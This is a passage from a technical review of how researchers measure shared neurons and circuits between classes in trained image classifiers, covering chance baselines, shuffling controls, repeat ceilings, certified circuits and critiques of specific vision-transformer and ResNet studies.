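Difference scores have a subtler effect. Write $\bar m_u$ for a unit's average over the $C$ class means. The difference score from the previous section then simplifies to

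$$d_{u,c}=\frac{C}{C-1}\left(m_{u,c}-\bar m_u\right)$$

For any one unit, these scores add up to zero over the classes, so a high score for one class forces lower scores for others. Suppose the classes are unrelated, their scores all have variance $\sigma^2$ across units, and every pair of classes has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of all $C$ scores is

$$C\sigma^2 + C(C-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

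But the sum is zero for every unit and has no variance. Setting the expression to zero gives $\rho = -1/(C-1)$.

For three classes this is −0.5, so a cat–dog correlation of 0.03 indicates similarity. That similarity mathematically lowers truck's correlation with both, so the −0.72 between cat and truck doesn't show that the network treats them as opposites.

With two classes the correlation is exactly −1, because each unit's cat score is its dog score with the sign reversed. The top units for cat are therefore the bottom units for dog. Barring ties, the two sets can't overlap when $k$ is at most $n/2$, and they share exactly $2k-n$ units when $k$ is larger. A study that compares only cats with dogs in this way will find separate sets in any network.

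The negative correlation between classes' scores weakens as classes are added. With ten unrelated classes it is −0.11. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected overlap between two sets of 51 units out of 512 is then about 3.5 units, compared with 5.1 if the scores were independent. With 100 classes the correlation is −0.01 and the expected overlap is 4.9, so the correction makes little difference. Scores defined as the ratio of a class mean to the whole-dataset mean are also negatively correlated, because a unit's ratios always average 1 over classes of equal size.

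### Controls for the labels, the images and the network

Shuffling the labels is a more direct way to measure the overlap that the procedure produces by itself. The researcher randomly reassigns the class labels to the images, recomputes every score and class set, measures the overlaps, and repeats this many times. The network and the images stay the same, so the shuffled results include the effects of always-active units, scale, crowded layers and the arithmetic of the scoring rule.

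The result depends heavily on that rule. After shuffling, each class is a random mixture of images, so all classes have nearly the same mean activations. Ranking by raw activity then selects nearly the same units for every class, and the Jaccard index approaches 1. An index of 0.5 for the real classes would be far above the simple baseline of 0.05 and far below the shuffled one. For difference scores, shuffling leaves only noise, which is largest in the most variable units, so the selected sets consist mostly of those units.

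Shuffling the class labels tests whether they affect the result. It doesn't simulate two unrelated real classes, because shuffled classes no longer differ systematically. Random sets of neurons matched by layer and activity come closer to simulating that case, and both comparisons are worth reporting.

Neither control shows that training produced the overlap. Photographs of fish and dolphins both contain a lot of blue, so even a random filter may respond similarly to them. Running the same procedure on an untrained network shows how much overlap comes from the images and the architecture. This check matters because Pochinkov and colleagues found a similar pattern of overlaps in a vision transformer with random weights.

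Their comparison used a single random initialisation, so it doesn't show how much untrained networks vary. The study also sized its sets by how much accuracy fell when they were removed, which can't be done in an untrained network because it has no accuracy to lose. If a researcher copies the sizes from the trained network, classes with large sets will have high one-sided overlaps in both networks. The two tables of overlaps will then look alike to some extent even if the networks have nothing else in common. Subtracting $|B|/n$ from each entry before comparing the tables removes that part of the resemblance. Pochinkov and colleagues say their interpretation would benefit from more rigorous statistical analysis.

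Training the classifier several times from different random weights rules out accidents of one run. Unit 40 in one network has no relation to unit 40 in another, so comparing the class sets across networks would be meaningless. The researcher instead checks whether the overlap values recur, for instance whether cat and dog share more units than cat and truck in every run. For claims about what training tends to produce, the sample size is the number of networks, so one network with 4,950 pairs of classes gives a sample size of one.

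### Controls for the choices made along the way

The overlap expected by chance grows with the cut-off $k$, and when the sets include every unit, all classes overlap completely. Plotting the measured overlap and its baseline at several set sizes, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the layer, tests whether a conclusion depends on the choice of $k$.

Geng and colleagues tested whether any input could match the activity patterns of two handwritten digits at once, and found that a small change in how they defined the patterns reversed the answer. When the patterns included only units that behaved the same way on every training image of a digit, they could construct an input to match any pair. When they lowered the requirement to 99% of the images, they could prove that no input matched two patterns.

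A researcher should also choose units on one group of images and test them on another. A unit near the cut-off may have entered the class set because of a few unusual photographs. If the researcher checks the unit's selectivity on the same photographs, it will look more selective than it is. This bias is largest when there are few images per class and many candidate units.

Comparing many class pairs creates a similar problem. Two random sets of 51 units out of 512 share ten or more about 2% of the time. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so we expect about one pair to share that many by chance. With 100 classes, we expect about a hundred of the 4,950 pairs to do so. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a pair must share at least 13 units when there are ten classes and at least 16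 when there are 100.

A shuffling test needs a different correction, because 1,000 shuffles are too few to estimate a probability as small as one in 100,000. The usual solution is to record the largest overlap among all pairs in each shuffle. A real pair's overlap is statistically significant if it exceeds that maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles.

The same caution applies to tests of what a set does. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of connections in a vision transformer that support a given behaviour. In one experiment they suppressed signals along circuits for weapon classes to stop an image-matching model from choosing captions with inserted words about danger. Its rate of choosing such captions fell from 11.7% to about 5%. Suppressing signals along the same number of random connections lowered it to about 9%. The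 specific effect of the circuits is therefore the difference between about 9% and about 5%, and comparing only with the untouched model would have overstated it.

### The repeat ceiling

The overlap expected by chance is the lower end of the scale, and the upper end is usually below 1. If a researcher splits the cat images in half and computes a set of cat neurons from each half, the two sets won't match perfectly. Their overlap is the repeat ceiling. If this ceiling is a Jaccard index of 0.6, an index of 0.55 between cat and dog means the procedure barely distinguishes the two classes.

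One can place an observed overlap between the two ends:

$$J_{\text{rel}}=\frac{J-J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{repeat}}-J_{\text{chance}}}$$

The repeat value can be the average of the two classes' ceilings. With a chance level of 0.05, an index of 0.30 rescales to 0.38 if the ceiling is 0.70, but to 0.83 if the ceiling is 0.35. The same raw index can therefore indicate moderate sharing or nearly as much sharing as the method can detect.

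The ceiling depends on how many images go into each set. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits per class from different samples of images. The circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6–0.8, which rose steadily as the samples grew from 8 images to 128. They attribute the imperfect match to redundancy, meaning that a network has several partly overlapping ways to recognise the same class. Redundancy may play a part, but the rise with sample size suggests that some of the mismatch was sampling noise. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images, so 20 samples of 128 must share some, which may have raised the ceiling slightly.

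The class-to-class overlaps should use samples of the same size as the repeats, because a ceiling computed from half the images is too low for class sets computed from all of them.

The measured overlap also depends on how a researcher combines the repeated runs. Keeping only the units that appear in every run gives a small, stable set, while keeping every unit that appears in any run gives a large set that overlaps with almost anything. If each run selected 10% of the units at random, the union of 20 runs would contain about 88% of them, and the unions for two unrelated classes would have a Jaccard index of about 0.78. Real runs agree much more than that, so their unions grow less, but taking the union still inflates the overlap.

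A ceiling is most clearly useful when raw overlap is extreme. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, trained small fully connected networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on non-image tasks. In one task, the input was 40 positive or negative signs, and the label was the product of the first three. He recorded which neurons were active for each input, then averaged the Jaccard index separately over pairs of inputs with the same label and pairs with different labels. He ran each setting 20 times.

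In one setting, the average index was 0.932 for inputs with different labels and 0.943 for inputs with the same label. The gap was only 0.011, so almost all of the overlap was common to every input. In another setting, the index was 0.344 between labels and 0.426 within labels. This larger gap of 0.082 shows that which neurons were active depended more on the label there.

Inactive neurons explain part of the extreme value. On average, 83% of the 1,000 hidden neurons in the first setting never fired, which left about 167, and a typical input activated about 137. Two random groups of 137 neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.07 if drawn from all 1,000, but about 0.70 if drawn only from the 167 that fired. Networks in this setting still reached perfect test accuracy, so they must have represented the label in how strongly neurons fired, or in the few neurons that differed between inputs.

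### Certifying which units belong

The repeat ceiling is one number for a whole set, so it doesn't show which members are reliable. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that tests each unit separately. If a unit passes, the method guarantees that small changes to the images won't reverse the decision to include or exclude it.

Their main experiments used ResNet-101, a residual network with 3,840 candidate channels at the outputs of its four main stages, and 50 ImageNet images per class. The procedure starts from any rule that picks units from a collection of images. By default the group scored channels by their relevance to the class and kept the same share of each layer, so a preference for certain layers couldn't affect the result. The certification then has three steps:

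1. Delete each image with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, apply the selection rule to the images that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, an average of 20 images remain each time.
2. Estimate $p_u$, the probability that the rule selects unit $u$.
3. Certify the unit as in the set if $p_u$ is above a threshold $\tau$ (0.95 in these experiments), and as out of the set if $1-p_u$ is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain.

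The method uses one batch of random deletions to guess whether a unit is in or out, and a fresh batch to test the guess, because reusing the first batch would bias the test towards the guess. It also applies a Bonferroni correction over all the channels, which roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ images in the collection. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the random deletion removes all the changed images, and the selection rule then sees the same data as before. The change can therefore alter $p_u$ by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^r$. A certified unit starts above $\tau$, so it stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p_{\text{del}}^r)\geq 0.5$. Solving for $r$ gives the number of changes that the certificate covers:

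$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

With the default settings, $r$ is 1, so the certificate covers adding, removing or replacing one image out of 50. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates $p_u$ from a finite number of samples.

According to the paper's theorem, a certified decision stays the same after the change, and according to its introduction, so does the whole certified circuit. The proof shows only that the majority decision stays the same. That guarantee is useful, but the certified set can still change. For example, a unit selected in 96% of the samples could fall to 56% after one replacement. Most samples would still include it, but it would be below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain and leave it out of the set. A unit that had narrowly missed the threshold could also enter the set.

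Covering more changes requires deleting more images, so it needs a larger collection. With 50 images, Anani and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply once the certificate covered more than about three changes, and the method abstained on up to three quarters of the units. With 1,000 images per class, the certificate could cover 59 changes, only about 6% of the collection, and the certified circuits still outperformed uncertified ones. Two separate samples of cat photographs differ in every image, so a certificate doesn't replace a repeat ceiling.

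The group also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds and found an average Jaccard index of 0.973 between the resulting circuits for the same class. The seeds changed only which images the method deleted, while the network and the 50 images stayed the same. The figure therefore shows that 1,000 samples are enough for a stable result, but it doesn't measure how the circuits would vary with new photographs or a newly trained network.

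Dropping the uncertain units appeared to help. When the group switched off every channel outside a class's circuit, certified circuits at their best size classified 95% of the class's images correctly, compared with 83% for uncertified ones, and used 34% of the channels instead of 70%. The group found and tested these circuits on the same 50 images, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic, although certified circuits also did better on four other image collections. The test used only images from the circuit's own class, so a network that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% for crocodiles. The benefit was much smaller when the group ranked channels by activation, which raised accuracy only from 80% to 82%, and in a vision transformer, where the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two points.

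When measuring overlap between classes, a researcher could use certification to count units certified for both classes separately from those whose membership is uncertain. Dropping the uncertain units may bias the comparison. In the eight-unit network, u3 and u4 are shared, but u4 has the lowest score in the cat set and u3 the lowest in the dog set. If the method abstained on these two memberships, cat and dog would have no units in common. Reporting the overlap with and without the uncertain units would show how much it depends on them. Certification adds little computation because the activations for each image need computing only once. In the group's tests, 1,000 samples took 2.4 times as long as a single run.

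### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge an overlap figure if the study reports:

- the network, the layers, the number of candidate units and how many of them never fire;
- the scoring rule, the cut-off and the number of images per class;
- the size of every class set and the number of units each pair shares, which allow readers to compute any of the measures;
- the overlap measure, with its direction if it is one-sided;
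- the chance baseline, including whether it allows for set size, layer, general activity and the arithmetic of the scoring rule;
- the repeat ceiling, from samples as large as those behind the class comparisons;
- the overlap and its baseline over a range of set sizes;
- results from several trained and several untrained networks, with the spread between them;
- which images chose the units and which images tested them;
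- the number of class pairs and the correction for testing them all.

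## Overlap found between classes in trained classifiers

Researchers have compared classes inside several kinds of trained network, from small digit readers to large vision transformers. Related classes usually overlap more than unrelated ones. How much of this overlap comes from training is harder to say, because similar photographs produce similar activity in almost any network. Only two of the five most relevant studies repeated their measurements on an untrained network.

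### Superclasses that lose accuracy together

Pochinkov and colleagues measured overlap and damage in the same network, a ViT-Base fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They removed each superclass's top-ranked MLP neurons until accuracy on it fell by about half, then repeated this with a target of 80%. They don't report which target produced the sets that averaged 12.5% of the neurons, with a spread of 6.0 percentage points.

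At the 50% target, similar classes tended to lose accuracy together, as fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles did. Comparing classes within a single removal gives fairly good evidence of shared neurons, because the same neurons are missing for every class. However, some classes may lose accuracy whichever neurons are removed. Subtracting each class's average loss over all the removals would correct for that.

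Comparing two removals is less reliable because the sets of neurons removed can differ in size. If removing class A's neurons hurts class B more than the reverse, this doesn't establish that B depends on A's features but A doesn't depend on B's. Suppose halving accuracy on fish required removing 18% of the neurons, while halving accuracy on reptiles required removing only 8%. Removing the fish set would then take out more than twice as many neurons and might do more harm for that reason alone. The study doesn't report removing random sets of the same sizes, which would show how much of the damage is due to size.

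Set size may also explain part of the loss of selectivity at the 80% target, which the group attributes to the untouched attention layers. A higher target requires more neurons, and the extra ones rank lower and favour the class less. Selectivity would therefore fall even if the attention layers contributed nothing.

The same paper applies the method to Mistral 7B, a language model, with types of text in place of image classes and a 20% target. Again, most of the damage was to related material. But removing the neurons chosen for philosophy papers hurt the model's predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons chosen for the proceedings themselves. Removing the neurons for computer code raised the score on abstract algebra questions to 118% of its original level. Removing neurons can therefore affect classes with no obvious relation to the targeted class, and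 an unexpected result needs a repeat run before anyone explains it.

### A similar pattern without training

Pochinkov's group then built the table of overlaps twice, once for the trained network and once for a ViT-Base with random weights. They report the same set sizes for both. The overall pattern was similar, but training changed it in three ways:

- More pairs of classes had an overlap close to the median.
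- The most extreme overlaps shrank, roughly in proportion to how dissimilar the two classes seem.
- Some similar classes that had shared little in the random network came to share much more. The superclasses "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" are the paper's example.

The vehicles are the most informative case. Both networks received the same photographs, so the photographs alone can't explain why the overlap rose. The division between the two superclasses is also partly arbitrary, since it separates the bus from the streetcar, so a network that learned what vehicles look like should show more overlap between them. But a comparison with only one random network can't show whether the rise is larger than the usual variation between random networks.

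The group reads the resemblance between the two tables as evidence for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018, holds that a network with random starting weights already contains a small subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone from those same weights. Applied to classes, the idea is that some neurons happen to suit fish before training begins, and training refines this structure instead of building it from nothing.

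Similarity between the input images could also explain the overlap, without any special neurons. An untrained network is a fixed random transformation of its input, so two classes with similar colours, brightness and textures tend to produce similar activations whatever the weights are. This would also account for the extreme overlaps in the random network. If a coarse property such as brightness determines most of the activity, all the bright classes will select much the same neurons and the dark classes will select others. Training would then add finer distinctions and make the overlaps less extreme.

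The rival explanation fits the evidence better. The lottery ticket hypothesis is about specific neurons and their initial weights. Pochinkov's group compared a downloaded, trained model with a newly randomised one, which almost certainly did not have the trained model's initial weights. They write that the selected neurons overlap between the two models, but their plots compare how much the classes overlap within each model. Two networks can have similar patterns of class overlap even if no neuron in one corresponds to any neuron in the other. The unequal set sizes add to the resemblance.

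Three experiments would help to separate the explanations:

1. Save a network's starting weights, train it, and compare each neuron's class scores before and after. If the lottery ticket reading is right, neurons in the fish set at the start should be in the fish set at the end more often than chance predicts. The rival explanation doesn't require any neuron to keep its role.
2. Measure how similar the classes are in raw pixels, for example in average colour and brightness, and check whether that predicts the overlaps in many random networks. If it does, image similarity is enough to explain the untrained pattern.
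3. Convert the photographs to grey and equalise their brightness. Overlaps that came from colour and brightness should shrink in the random network, while overlaps that came from learned shapes should survive in the trained one.

Both explanations could be partly true, so the first experiment matters most. It is the only one of the three that follows individual neurons.

Another comparison in the study showed a clearer difference between the trained network and the random one. The group sorted each layer's neurons into 96 equal clusters by the similarity of their incoming weights, then counted how many of a class's neurons fell into each cluster. They summarised the counts as a number that is 1 if all of the class's neurons are in one cluster and 0.5 if they are spread evenly. Class neurons were more concentrated in the trained network, especially in its early layers.

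If 384 neurons (12.5% of a layer) were chosen at random from 96 clusters of 32, the expected score would be about 0.63 rather than 0.5, because some clusters would contain more of the chosen neurons than others by chance. Random weights also contain no real groups for the clustering to find, so the result may mainly show that training gives some neurons similar weights. That would still imply that classes draw on groups of similar detectors, but not that each group serves one class.

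### Painting out the object

Two dog breeds might share units simply because photographs of dogs often include grass. Żukowska and colleagues controlled for background in two 12-layer vision transformers: a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. OpenCLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the encoded name of each class and choosing the closest.

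The group compared connections instead of neurons. Each attention layer in these models consists of twelve heads, which move information between patches separately. Every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total, and later parts of the network read from that total. A connection is the contribution of one part to what a later part reads. Under the group's rules, a model of this size has about 2,000 connections. The search for a class's circuit works as follows:

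1. Take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly. For each one, make a copy in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background.
2. Run the network on both versions and record what every part contributes.
3. Go through the connections one at a time, replacing the contribution from the original photograph with the one from the painted copy. If the output for the class hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the original and keep the connection in the circuit.

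A connection that carries information only about grass has nearly the same value in both versions, so replacing it changes almost nothing and it is left out of the circuit. The same is true of a connection that carries a constant signal for every image, which is a common cause of inflated overlap. The method does not remove resemblance between the objects themselves, such as the similar ears, fur and proportions of two corgi breeds. The painted area may also leave traces that the network can detect.

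A circuit is faithful if the network still recognises the class when only the circuit's connections carry the original photograph and the rest carry the painted copy. In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections, or under about 200, kept near-perfect accuracy. The best competing method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many for comparable accuracy. These results show that a small share of the connections is enough to recognise a class. They don't show that the circuit is specific to that class because, as with certified circuits, the test used only images of the circuit's own class.

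A different experiment, on images with misleading words printed over them, gives evidence that such circuits carry specific information. OpenCLIP often answers with the printed word instead of the object. Suppressing the text signal along the circuits for these words lowered this error rate from 39.1% to 2.8% when the print was large, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the same number of connections outside the circuits had little effect on the errors until the model's accuracy began to collapse.

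Circuits overlapped more between classes that were similar in meaning and appearance. In OpenCLIP, the Pembroke corgi's circuit had a higher Jaccard index with the Cardigan corgi's than with those of the revolver or the tench, a fish. The revolver's circuit overlapped most with those of the rifle and the assault rifle. The group does not report how much overlap would be expected by chance. It also tuned the search separately for each class to keep accuracy above 80%, so circuits can differ in size, which affects the index.

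The baseline for these overlaps is 0.6–0.8, the overlap between separate circuits for the same class. When the group compared only the connections that appeared in all 20 of a class's runs, dog breeds still shared more with each other than with unrelated classes, so unstable connections can't explain the result. The instability came disproportionately from connections that start at attention heads.

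The paper's strongest claim concerns merged circuits. Working with ten ImageNet classes, the researchers joined the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could tell them apart without further training. They conclude that the model may organise computation into "separable mechanisms rather than entangled representations".

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. If two classes used exactly the same circuit, merging their circuits would change nothing, and the network would still tell the classes apart. A better test would remove the connections found only in the first class's circuit and check that the network still recognizes the second class.

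In a further experiment, the same group searched directly for a circuit that distinguishes each pair of classes. Most of the connections in these circuits also appeared in the separate circuits of both classes, which suggests that classes share connections. This result probably overstates the sharing, because the group counted a connection as part of a class's circuit if it appeared in any of that class's runs. Counting only the core connections would be stricter, but two classes could still share a connection and use different neurons at either end of it, because each connection carries the whole output of a head or an MLP.

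### One neuron from each layer

At the opposite extreme, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, chose a single MLP neuron per layer for each image. In a 12-layer model this gives a path of 12 neurons out of 36,864. They built the path from the first layer onwards, each time adding the neuron that gave the path the highest joint score:

$$\text{JAS}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

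$F$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and $\bar w_n$ is the actual activation of the chosen neuron in layer $n$. The integral accumulates the gradients as the activations of all the chosen neurons increase together from zero to their actual values. For a single neuron, the score equals the probability lost when its activation is set to zero. This no longer holds for several neurons, because the formula multiplies each neuron's activation by every neuron's gradient. The average score in the largest model was 1.0086, but a probability can change by at most 1. The score can still be useful for ranking neurons.

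Setting the path neurons to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, while removing the most active neuron in each layer raised it by 0.07 points. In a network of nearly the same design that was pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, removing the path neurons lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, and removing the most active neurons lowered it by 2.8 points. Removing a dozen well-chosen neurons can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, but high activity is a poor criterion for choosing them.

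Wang and colleagues compared classes by recording how often each neuron appeared in the paths of a class's 50 validation images, then taking the cosine similarity between these frequency tables. For randomly chosen classes, the most similar 5% of other classes tended to be related in meaning and the least similar 5% unrelated. They support this with examples rather than a statistic over all classes. They also don't report a repeat ceiling, meaning how similar the tables are when the same class is measured again.

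The score complicates the interpretation because it starts from the output for the correct class. If "rifle" and "revolver" have similar weights in the output layer, their gradients will be similar throughout the network. Their paths could then be similar even if the two classes produce different activity in the hidden layers. That similarity would still be learned, but it wouldn't show that the two classes activate the same neurons.

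In a pruning test from the same study, keeping only the top five path neurons per layer for each class and removing every other MLP neuron still gave 54.1% accuracy on held-out images. Keeping the five most active neurons per layer instead gave 53.2%. Since the choice of neurons made so little difference, most of the remaining accuracy probably came from elsewhere, and the attention layers that Pochinkov's group suspected are the obvious candidate. However, the test made classification easier by using each image's correct class to choose which neurons to keep.

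### Neurons that are silent for both classes

High overlaps can also come from neurons that neither class activates. In 2022, Geng and colleagues reported some of the highest overlaps, for the on-and-off patterns of MNIST digits in fully connected networks. For each digit, they gave the largest share of its pattern that also appeared in any one other digit's pattern.

These shares ranged from 93% to 98% when a neuron had to behave the same way on every training image, from 83% to 91% when 99% of the images were enough, and from 90% to 93% when a bare majority was enough. Under the majority requirement, every pattern includes every neuron as either on or off, so a digit and its closest match agree on the usual state of about nine neurons in ten.

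That agreement may not indicate much sharing. If each digit switched on a random share $p$ of the neurons, two digits would agree on $p^2+(1-p)^2$ of them. They would agree on 68% if $p$ were 20%, and on just over 90% if $p$ were 5%. Neurons that never fire for any digit would raise the agreement further. The study reports neither the share of neurons that are usually on nor a chance baseline, and it compares each digit with the closest of the other nine. The figures are mainly of historical interest, and a modern version would count the "on" neurons separately.

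### Preferred classes in a spiking network

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studies the question using each neuron's preferred class. Its main network is an 18-layer residual network with spiking neurons, which either fire or stay silent at each time step. The network processes each image over four steps and reaches 72.18% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The researchers treated every position in a channel as a separate neuron and recorded roughly 8,000 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they computed the mutual information between its spike count and each class.

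They then looked for neurons in the previous layer that tended to fire at the same time as a given neuron. To estimate how much correlation chance would produce, they shifted the firing records against each other 150 times so that the images no longer lined up. They counted a pair as connected if its real correlation was more than four standard deviations above the shifted average. About 7.8% of pairs between the first two layers met this threshold, as did 13.9% between the last two.

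The researchers examined the 20% of last-layer neurons that were most informative about class. When more of a neuron's connected inputs fired together, the image's class tended to be closer to the neuron's preferred class. Since neurons also fired more when more of their inputs did, this suggests that related classes activate a neuron more than distant ones do. That would produce overlap between class sets, although the researchers did not build or compare these sets. Mutual information is also high for a neuron that one class reliably silences, so a neuron's "preferred" class may not always be the one that excites it most.

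The study's most useful control was to permute the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys what the network learned. In the early and middle layers, the distribution of correlations and the share of significant pairs stayed largely the same. However, neurons lost their characteristic responses to inputs, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups. Much of the correlation in the earlier layers must therefore come from the images and the architecture. This agrees with what Pochinkov's group saw in their untrained transformer.

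### Which findings survive the strictest control

The percentages and indices from these studies aren't comparable with each other, because the studies count different things. Their controls can be compared directly.

| Study | Network and data | What it compares | Control for chance or image similarity | Repeats within a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and colleagues | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | MLP neurons in all layers | One untrained network | None |
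| Żukowska and colleagues | ViT-B and OpenCLIP, ImageNet | Connections between heads and MLPs | Object painted out | 20 circuits per class |
| Wang and colleagues | Four vision transformers, ImageNet | One MLP neuron per layer and image | None for class similarity | None |
| Geng and colleagues | Fully connected networks, MNIST | Neurons usually on or off | None for overlap | None |
| *Rare Events, Real Signals* | Spiking residual network, CIFAR-100 | Preferred classes and correlated firing | Shifted firing records, permuted weights | None for class preferences |

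The strictest control is a network without learned weights, because it includes the combined effects of the images, the architecture and the scoring rule. The untrained transformer produced a similar broad pattern of overlaps between superclasses, so that pattern is not evidence of learning. The rise in overlap between the two groups of vehicles is evidence of learning, though from a comparison with only one untrained network. The greater concentration of class neurons in clusters is also evidence of learning. In the spiking network, the coherent groups in the deeper layers are evidence of learning, but the correlations in the earlier layers are not.

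The results for corgis and weapons don't depend on the background, and those for the dog breeds also hold among the connections that every run recovered. An untrained network can't serve as a control, because it recognises no class and so has no circuit to find. A possible substitute is a network trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels. It can memorise its training images, so it would have circuits for its "classes", but the members of a class would have nothing in common. The overlap between those circuits would show how much sharing the method finds when no two classes are related.

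## What a shared unit does and does not show

Two classes can share a highly active unit for at least four reasons. The unit may be active for almost everything, detect a feature that both classes have, detect a background common to images of both, or respond to several unrelated things. An overlap score does not distinguish between these cases. Only a shared feature of the classes, such as fur, supports the usual interpretation that the network has found a resemblance between the classes themselves.

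### Telling the reasons apart

Take a unit that is in the class sets for both dolphins and seals. To check whether it is simply active for almost everything, a researcher can look at its responses to the other classes. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, summarise such responses with the label entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of the unit's total activation that comes from class $c$, the entropy is

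$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all the activation comes from one class. With natural logarithms, $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of classes, which is 2 for a unit that responds equally to dolphins and seals and to no other class, and 100 for one that responds equally to every class in CIFAR-100. Lim's group used only the images that activated each element most strongly. A check for constant activity should use all the images, because a unit's few strongest responses can come from one class even if the unit is active on every image.

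The background is harder to rule out, because most photographs of dolphins and seals contain water. Painting out the object, as Żukowska and colleagues did, tests for this directly. If the unit stays active when only the water remains, the animal isn't necessary to activate it. The reverse test puts the same animal on a different background. Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of birds against land or water, is useful for this. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) includes examples of learned features in CLIP that respond to those two backgrounds. Like OpenCLIP, CLIP matches images with captions.

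Suppose the unit responds weakly to most classes and stops responding when the animal is removed from the image. It may detect something dolphins and seals have in common, such as flippers, or it may be polysemantic. Cropping each photograph to the region that activates the unit often shows which explanation is right, because the crops should show the same thing in both classes if the unit detects a common property. But people can overlook a common property or imagine one, so two research groups examined a unit's inputs instead.

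### Tracing what feeds a unit

A channel that detects fur on two breeds of dog should get its input from much the same channels in the previous layer for both breeds. A channel that detects two unrelated things should get it from different ones. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a test for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a residual network trained on ImageNet:

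1. Call a channel relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to the class's output, in at least 75% of the class's training images. An equal share among the 2,048 channels would be about 0.05%.
2. For a channel relevant to two classes, calculate how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to it, averaged over the images of each class. This gives one list of contributions per class.
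3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, and call the channel polysemantic for those classes if the similarity is below 0.5.

The group's main example is channel 1660, which is relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Its two lists have a similarity of 0.47, so it only just qualifies.

The supplement to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* compares these similarities with distances in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. Almost all the class pairs with a similarity below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet, which suggests that they shared a channel without sharing a concept. But the researchers used this comparison to choose the 0.5 threshold by hand, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Most pairs of ImageNet classes are far apart in WordNet anyway, and classes with distant meanings can still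 share a visible shape or texture.

The group then split each polysemantic channel in two. Let $a$ be the input from earlier channels that matter mainly for clocks, $b$ the input from those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and $r$ the rest. The original channel computes $a+b+r$. One new channel computes $a+r$ and another computes $b+r$. Both include $r$, so a third channel computes $r$ alone and the network subtracts it:

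$$(a+r)+(b+r)-r=a+b+r$$

The total is the same as before, so the network's predictions don't change. Averaged over all the channels that the group split, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation on images of the first class, and the second had −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%.

These figures come from validation images, so the split holds for new photographs. But the procedure sorts connections by the class they matter to, and tunes the sorting to make the two new channels respond as differently as possible. It might therefore partly split a channel that detects fur in both breeds into one channel for each breed. Applying the procedure to channels with similarities well above 0.5 would show how much of the separation it creates.

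Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, trace a unit's inputs without using class labels. They take the 100 images that activate the unit most and calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to it, again multiplying activation by gradient. They then sort the images into two clusters by these contributions. One ResNet-50 unit responded to both printed letters and orcas, and the clusters separated the letter images from the orca images.

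The clustering method always returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, so getting two clusters is not evidence that a unit is polysemantic. To estimate how common such units are, the group clustered each unit's image crops by appearance, as measured by CLIP, and checked how much more alike the crops became within each cluster. Similarity increased substantially for a few hundred of the 2,048 units. The group considers most of the others largely monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one kind of thing.

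This count misses units that respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because it uses only the images that activate each unit most strongly. It can also wrongly include units whose common feature is easy to overlook. Unit 271 responded to toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP placed in separate clusters, but the unit's inputs were similar for both, and it seems to detect triangular shapes. Sharing such a unit reflects a real resemblance, though few people would think to compare the two objects.

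Tracing a unit's inputs doesn't show whether two classes share fur or a background of water, because either would arrive through the same earlier channels for both classes. Different inputs also don't always mean unrelated concepts. A network might recognise a dog's face from the front and from the side through different channels, then combine them in one unit. The background test and the input test therefore work best together.

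### More features than units

Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic units, and it starts from the same shortage of units that rules out private groups of units in some networks. As *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the layer represents features as overlapping combinations of units, so some units serve several features whether or not those features have anything in common.

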